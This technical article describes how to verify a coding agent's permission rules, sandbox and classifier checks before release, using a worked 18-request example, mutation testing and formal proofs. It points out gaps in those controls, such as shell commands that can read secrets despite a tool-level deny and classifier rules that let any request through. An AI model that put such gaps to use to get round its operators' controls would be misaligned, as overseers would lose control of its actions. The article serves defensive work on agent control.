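Even if 3,000 test scenarios produce no conflicts, the true conflict rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean 100 conflicts a day for an agent that handles 100,000 daily requests. This upper limit assumes that the scenarios resemble real requests and that the judge catches every conflict. A new model may respond differently to the same text, so the tester would have to repeat the tests after each upgrade.

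### Vagueness on purpose

OpenAI considers some of this vagueness acceptable. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later interpretation. For example, no rule may mention desktops, but a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" almost certainly doesn't want it to delete every file. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI writes that models need good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Exact rules can do badly in such cases. The compiled airline rule that blocked every change to basic-economy flights also blocked the cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. A model that had read the whole policy might have allowed them.

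OpenAI leaves room for judgement but aims for rules that are fully consistent with one another. It expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models grow more capable and act more independently. To show how to decide hard cases without writing a rule for each, it relies mainly on worked examples. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If he is right, models will have to settle conflicts between equally ranked principles with less guidance than OpenAI intended.

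An operator can enforce the clear cases and still leave room for judgement in the cases that need it. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check from the proposed call and the current data. "Never push" can be checked this way, so an operator can put it in the permission settings as well as the prompt. A program can't check "Don't make changes the user would regret", because that depends on what the user will think later.

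## A worked check of an agent policy before release

An operator who moves the clear-cut rules from the prompt into the permission settings can check those settings before any agent runs under them. If there are only a few kinds of request, the check fits on a page.

Suppose a coding agent can read files, write files and run commands. It can do so in three places: the project folder, a folder of secrets such as passwords, and the operating system's own files. (For a command, the place is the folder where it starts.) A session is attended if a person is there to answer prompts, and otherwise unattended. This gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ possible requests. The engine uses first-match and denies by default, and the operator has written seven rules:

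1. Allow reading in attended sessions.
2. Allow reading in unattended sessions.
3. Deny reading secrets.
4. Deny writing to system files.
5. Ask before writing.
6. Allow writing to the project in attended sessions.
7. Ask before running commands in attended sessions.

One rule could replace the first two, but an operator might easily end up with both by allowing reads for daytime work first and for overnight jobs later.

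### What each rule decides

Let $M(i)$ be the set of requests that rule $i$ matches. Under first-match, a rule decides only the requests that no earlier rule has matched:

$$D(i) = M(i) \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} M(j).$$

In *Removing Redundancy from Packet Classifiers*, Liu and Gouda (2004) call $D(i)$ the "resolving set" of rule $i$. If this set is empty, earlier rules match everything that rule $i$ matches, so rule $i$ never takes effect.

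| Rule | Requests it matches | Requests it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow reading, attended | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Allow reading, unattended | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Deny reading secrets | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Deny writing to system files | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Ask before writing | 6 | 4 |
| 6. Allow writing to the project, attended | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Ask before running commands, attended | 3 | 3 |
| Default: deny | | 3 |

The last column must add up to 18, because exactly one rule or the default decides each request.

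Rule 3 matches requests to read secrets in both attended and unattended sessions. Rule 1 has already allowed the attended requests and rule 2 the unattended ones, so the agent can read every password in the folder. Neither rule alone covers everything rule 3 matches, so a tool that compares rules in pairs would miss the fault. Rule 3 applies to fewer places than rule 1 but to more types of session, so the Firewall Policy Advisor would report the pair as a correlation. It would report the same for rules 2 and 3, so the operator would see two warnings and no error.

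A human reader could miss it too. *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies* (Zaliva, 2009) compares an overridden rule to unreachable code in a program, and points out that the policy looks fine at a glance because the rule is there.

Rule 6 is easier to catch because it only has to be compared with rule 5, which covers every write, including the one that rule 6 allows. Liu and Gouda cite a survey by Gupta of 793 rule lists from Internet providers and companies, in which an average of 7.8% of rules were each covered by a single earlier rule. That figure includes cases like rule 6 but not those like rule 3, so the full share of rules with no effect was probably higher.

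### Changing the precedence or the order

Now suppose the engine checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, as Claude Code does. Rule 3 then takes effect, so the agent can't read secrets. Rule 6 still does nothing, because asking is stricter than allowing. The other 16 decisions stay the same.

If the engine uses first-match, the operator can get the same result by moving rule 3 to the top. Moving a rule can change decisions only for the requests it matches. Rule 3 matches two, and the policy had allowed both, so exactly two decisions change:

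- reading secrets in an attended session, from allow to deny
- reading secrets in an unattended session, from allow to deny

The two repaired policies agree on all 18 requests, but a later edit could make them differ. If a colleague adds "allow reading" at the top, the first-match agent can read secrets again.

An operator can also test a requirement by adding it as the first rule in a copy of the policy and checking whether any decisions change. If none do, the policy already met the requirement. Otherwise, each request whose decision changes is one on which the original policy violates it. Acharya and Gouda (2011), in *Brief Announcement*, report a general result of this kind: removing redundant rules from a firewall is equivalent to verifying that the firewall has a given property.

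A second requirement might be that an unattended session never waits for a person. The operator seems to have intended this for commands, since rule 7 covers only attended sessions. But under rule 5 the agent must ask before every write, so an overnight job could stall when it tries to write to the project or the secrets folder. No two rules conflict on either write, and a search for covered rules would not find the problem.

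The repair for rule 6 depends on what the operator wanted. Deleting it changes no decision. Moving it above rule 5 lets the agent write to the project without asking while someone is present. In the engine that applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, moving the rule would have no effect, and the operator would have to narrow rule 5 instead.

### Adding a sandbox

Suppose the agent also runs in a sandbox that refuses every write outside the project. The permission rules still apply first, so the agent may ask a person about a write that the sandbox will refuse anyway. Those requests are

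$$\{q : F(q) = \text{ask}\} \cap \{q : \text{the sandbox refuses } q\}.$$

The two cases are writing to the secrets folder in an attended session and in an unattended one. In the attended session, the person reads the prompt, approves the write and sees it fail. In the unattended session, the same thing happens when somebody returns to answer the prompt, unless the engine treats an unanswered prompt as a denial.

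Neither layer is wrong by itself. The operator can change the decision for these two requests to deny, which avoids the prompts and also protects the folder if someone switches the sandbox off. If the agent needs to write there, the operator would need to change the sandbox instead.

### One test for each rule

Testing can find the same covered rules without the formula. For each rule, the operator picks a request that the rule should decide, writes down the decision the rule gives, and sends the request to the engine. For the original list, the results are:

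| Rule | Request | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read project, attended | allow | allow |
| 2 | Read project, unattended | allow | allow |
| 3 | Read secrets, attended | deny | **allow** |
| 4 | Write system, attended | deny | deny |
| 5 | Write secrets, attended | ask | ask |
| 6 | Write project, attended | allow | **ask** |
| 7 | Run in project, attended | ask | ask |

Two tests fail, one for each covered rule. They fail only because each expected answer came from the rule itself. A common shortcut is to run the requests once and record the engine's answers as the expected ones. All seven tests would then pass, even though the policy lets the agent read secrets.

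A failed test doesn't always mean the policy has a fault. If the operator had tested rule 5 with a write to a system file, the engine would have denied the write instead of asking, because rule 4 is a deliberate exception.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a program makes one small change to the policy, such as deleting a rule, and runs the tests again. If all the tests still pass, the altered policy, called a mutant, has survived, and someone should find out why.

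Suppose the operator took the shortcut, so the seven tests contain the engine's recorded answers. The table shows what happens when a program deletes each rule or swaps two neighbouring rules.

| Change | Decisions that change | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 | 3 | yes |
| Delete rule 2 | 3 | yes |
| Delete rule 3 | 0 | no |
| Delete rule 4 | 2 | yes |
| Delete rule 5 | 4 | yes |
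| Delete rule 6 | 0 | no |
| Delete rule 7 | 3 | yes |
| Swap rules 2 and 3 | 1 | no |
| Swap rules 4 and 5 | 2 | yes |
| Swap rules 5 and 6 | 1 | yes |

(The other three swaps involve rules that share no requests, so they change nothing.)

No test could detect the deletion of rule 3 or rule 6, because the policy makes the same 18 decisions without them. Mutation testing therefore exposes both rules, even though the recorded answers don't show the fault. Swapping rules 2 and 3 would deny reading secrets in unattended sessions, but this mutation survives because the tests read secrets only in an attended session. The operator should add a test that reads secrets in an unattended session.

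Deleting a rule may change no decisions even if the rule decides some requests. Suppose an eighth rule denied commands in unattended sessions. Deleting it would change nothing, because the default already denies them. Reversing a rule's decision distinguishes such a rule from a covered one. Changing the eighth rule to "allow" would change three decisions, whereas reversing rule 3, which is covered, has no effect.

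A covered rule can also take effect after somebody edits another rule. If the operator deletes rule 5, rule 6 applies and the agent writes to the project without asking. Deleting rules one at a time and recalculating $D(i)$ each time is therefore safer.

### How many faults tests catch

Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied mutation testing to 11 XACML policies with between 2 and 15 rules. They used 11 kinds of change, including reversing a rule's decision, making a condition always true and replacing the combining algorithm. They compared three sets of requests:

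| Requests | Average number per policy | Rules covered | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 89% | 47% |
| Selected from the random ones, with the same coverage | 3.6 | 89% | 38% |
| Generated by change-impact analysis | 5.6 | 99% | 59% |

Here, a rule counts as covered if some request reaches it and it contributes to the decision. Even the requests that reached 99% of rules failed to detect about two in five mutants, so reaching a rule is a weak test of it.

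The generated requests did better than the random ones largely because of one policy, for a conference-management system. None of the 50 random requests reached any of its rules, while the generated ones caught 96% of its mutants. Without that policy, the generated requests caught about 55% of mutants on average and the random ones about 52%. There were also only about a tenth as many generated requests, which matters if a person has to check each answer.

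The requests caught fewer than 11% of the mutants with a different combining algorithm. A request that matches only one rule usually gets the same decision under any combining rule, so it can't detect this change. In the 18-request policy, five requests match rules that disagree, but only the two reads of secrets get different decisions under first-match than under deny, then ask, then allow. Martin and Xie add that some of their mutants may not have changed any decision, in which case no request could have caught them.

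Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, tested whole agents instead of policies alone. They used ten systems in which several agents hand work to each other and each may use only certain tools. They made 1,084 mutants by changing permissions, tools, instructions and the links between agents. Because a model's behaviour varies, they ran each test three times, 29,601 runs in total, and took the majority result.

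In 177 mutants, an agent could be led to make a tool call that the original system forbade. Tests like a developer's quick checks caught 56% of these, tests of whether agents complete their tasks caught 50%, and a random sample of tests caught 40%. A full set that tried every forbidden combination of agent and tool caught them all by definition, because the researchers used that set to decide which mutants counted as detectable.

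The ordinary tests caught 19–28% of the mutants that removed a restriction, their lowest rate for any type of mutation. This fault was less dangerous than it sounds, because in this experiment the tool stayed unavailable without the restriction. The tests caught 49–62% of the mutants that turned a restriction into a permission.

Ordinary tests miss these faults because they ask agents to do permitted work, and a missing restriction shows up only when an agent tries a forbidden call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh used GPT-4.1 mini, and a better-behaved model could make the faults harder to find. An operator can avoid this problem by sending forbidden requests straight to the policy engine. The engine will also give the same answer every time if its decision doesn't depend on a model.

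Mutation testing can also measure a verifier. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn written policies into NGAC, a standard that represents users, resources and permissions as a graph, and then checks the result for missing sentences, contradictions and other faults. When the researchers introduced 918 structural errors, the system found 99.7% of them. But it found only 37.7% of plausible-looking errors that gave someone too much access. Detection was lowest, at 9.2%, for errors that replaced an item in the policy with its broader category. In the 18-request policy, a similar mistake would be to write "allow reading" when the operator meant "allow reading the project".

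A tester can't calculate $D(i)$ for written instructions but can still change the text. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a model that writes faulty versions of an agent's prompt, with mistakes a careless developer might make. In its experiments, 87% of the intended faults changed the agent's behaviour, and the researchers left out the rest. *AgentAssay* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's tools, model and context. It distinguishes changes that should affect behaviour, such as dropping an instruction, from changes that shouldn't, such as using a synonym.

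### Where exact checking stops

The hand calculation worked because every request fitted into 18 cells. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million requests, which a computer can still check one by one, and an SMT solver can often handle policies with too many requests to list. But some policy questions are hard in the worst case. Habib and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that the safety problem for NGAC is coNP-complete, which means that a witness is easy to check once found, but no known method can quickly rule one out in every case.

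A wildcard pattern such as `npm *` matches infinitely many commands, but a program can still calculate exactly how such patterns overlap and differ if they contain only fixed text and asterisks, because they then describe regular languages. For the rules "allow `npm *`" and "deny `* --force`", it could return `npm install --force` as a command on which they conflict. Basile and Lioy extended the analysis of conflicting and unnecessary rules from packet filters to application-level firewalls. With agents, the difficulty is often reproducing the engine's details, such as whether it splits a line that joins two commands. If the analyser does this differently from the engine, its results apply to a different policy.

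**Text and effect.** The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project specifies, so the same command can do different things before and after the agent edits that script. The place in a request is only the folder where a command starts. With rule 3 at the top, the policy denies every request to read secrets with the reading tool, but a command that starts in the project folder could still open a file of secrets. The policy would treat that command as "run in project", and under rule 7 a person would decide whether to allow it. A sandbox acts on what a command does, so it could block the read, but the one in this example restricts only writes.

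Some decisions depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent has already read a secret. Adding that fact to each request doubles the number of cases from 18 to 36, and ten such facts would make 18,432. A running total, such as money spent, can take too many values to list, so the proof has to show that no step can break the limit. Marmorstein and Kearns show that earlier events can also make a correct analysis misleading. Their firewall let only internal machines start web connections, but it accepted all traffic on connections that were already open. When they asked which hosts could send web traffic through it, their tool returned "any host", which was technically true. They got the answer they needed by asking only about new connections.

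### Treating a classifier as unknown

A classifier's judgement is harder to analyse than a pattern, because nobody can list the commands it will call safe. The operator can instead assume that it might give either answer. If $F(q, c)$ is the policy's decision on request $q$ when the classifier answers $c$, the possible decisions are

$$\{F(q, \text{safe}),\; F(q, \text{unsafe})\}.$$

A request is certain to be denied only if both decisions are "deny". A guarantee proved this way doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy.

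The classifier's position in the list affects how much the operator can prove. The table starts from the repaired policy, with rule 3 at the top, and adds one rule in three different ways.

| Added rule | Certain to be denied | Could go ahead without asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 |
| At the bottom: allow unattended commands in the project if the classifier says "safe" | 6 | 5 |
| At the top: allow anything if the classifier says "safe" | 0 | 18 |
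| At the top: deny anything if the classifier says "unsafe" | 7 | 4 |

With a general "allow if safe" rule at the top, the operator can't guarantee any denial, because one wrong answer from the classifier can let any request through. A classifier that can only deny preserves all seven denials, but then no request is certain to be allowed, and a mistaken "unsafe" could stop an overnight job. The narrow rule at the bottom makes the outcome of only one request uncertain.

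The operator can treat a person's answer to a prompt the same way. With the sandbox on, a write to the secrets folder fails whether the person approves or refuses, so the operator can prove that the writing tool won't change that folder.

If a policy consults a classifier several times, an analysis that treats every answer as independent can produce false alarms. When two rules use the same answer about the same command, the analysis should give that answer the same value in both. Estimating how often the classifier is wrong still requires testing, but that estimate applies only to the uncertain requests.

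### Cheaper proofs

A table of all 18 requests is enough to prove how the policy handles them, but proofs about the software that applies a policy used to take too much work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that has historically taken experts years. The model's own reliability matters little here because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small proof-checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

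The same approach could be used on coding agents' permission engines, some of which have not followed their documented order of precedence. As with Cedar and LEANGUARD, proofs about these engines would not check the operator's own rules.

Each proof also has a limited scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that Anthropic's results cover particular entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a model of the computer and operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes stating what to prove and choosing the right assumptions.

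### An order of checks for a release

Checks that need only the policy file should come first, because they are cheap and their repairs can change later results. A reasonable order is:

1. **Write the requirements.** List what the agent must never do and what it must be able to do. Record the engine's version, combining rule and default decision. Doing this before reading the rules makes it less likely that the list will repeat their mistakes.
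2. **Check the names.** Confirm that every tool, argument and folder in the rules exists and that the engine recognises it.
3. **Find the covered rules.** Calculate $D(i)$ for each rule. Where it is empty, ask the rule's author whether to delete the rule, move it or narrow another one.
4. **Check the requirements.** Include the sandbox and any hooks, and treat answers from classifiers and people as unknown. Keep every witness.
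5. **Compare with the policy now in use.** Someone who knows the purpose of the change should read every decision that differs, including those caused by repairs in the earlier steps.
6. **Test the running engine.** Load all the settings files that will apply. Send one request for each rule, every witness from the earlier steps and a sample of forbidden requests. Take the expected answers from the requirements.
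7. **Mutate the policy.** Delete rules, swap them, reverse their decisions and change the combining rule. Add a test for each survivor that changes a decision.
8. **Release in stages.** Start with a few sessions that between them cover every configuration the policy will reach, and review what the agent was allowed to do as well as what the engine refused.

The operator should repeat the sixth step after every engine update. A new classifier needs fresh accuracy tests, but guarantees that hold whichever answer the classifier gives remain valid as long as the rules and the engine stay the same.
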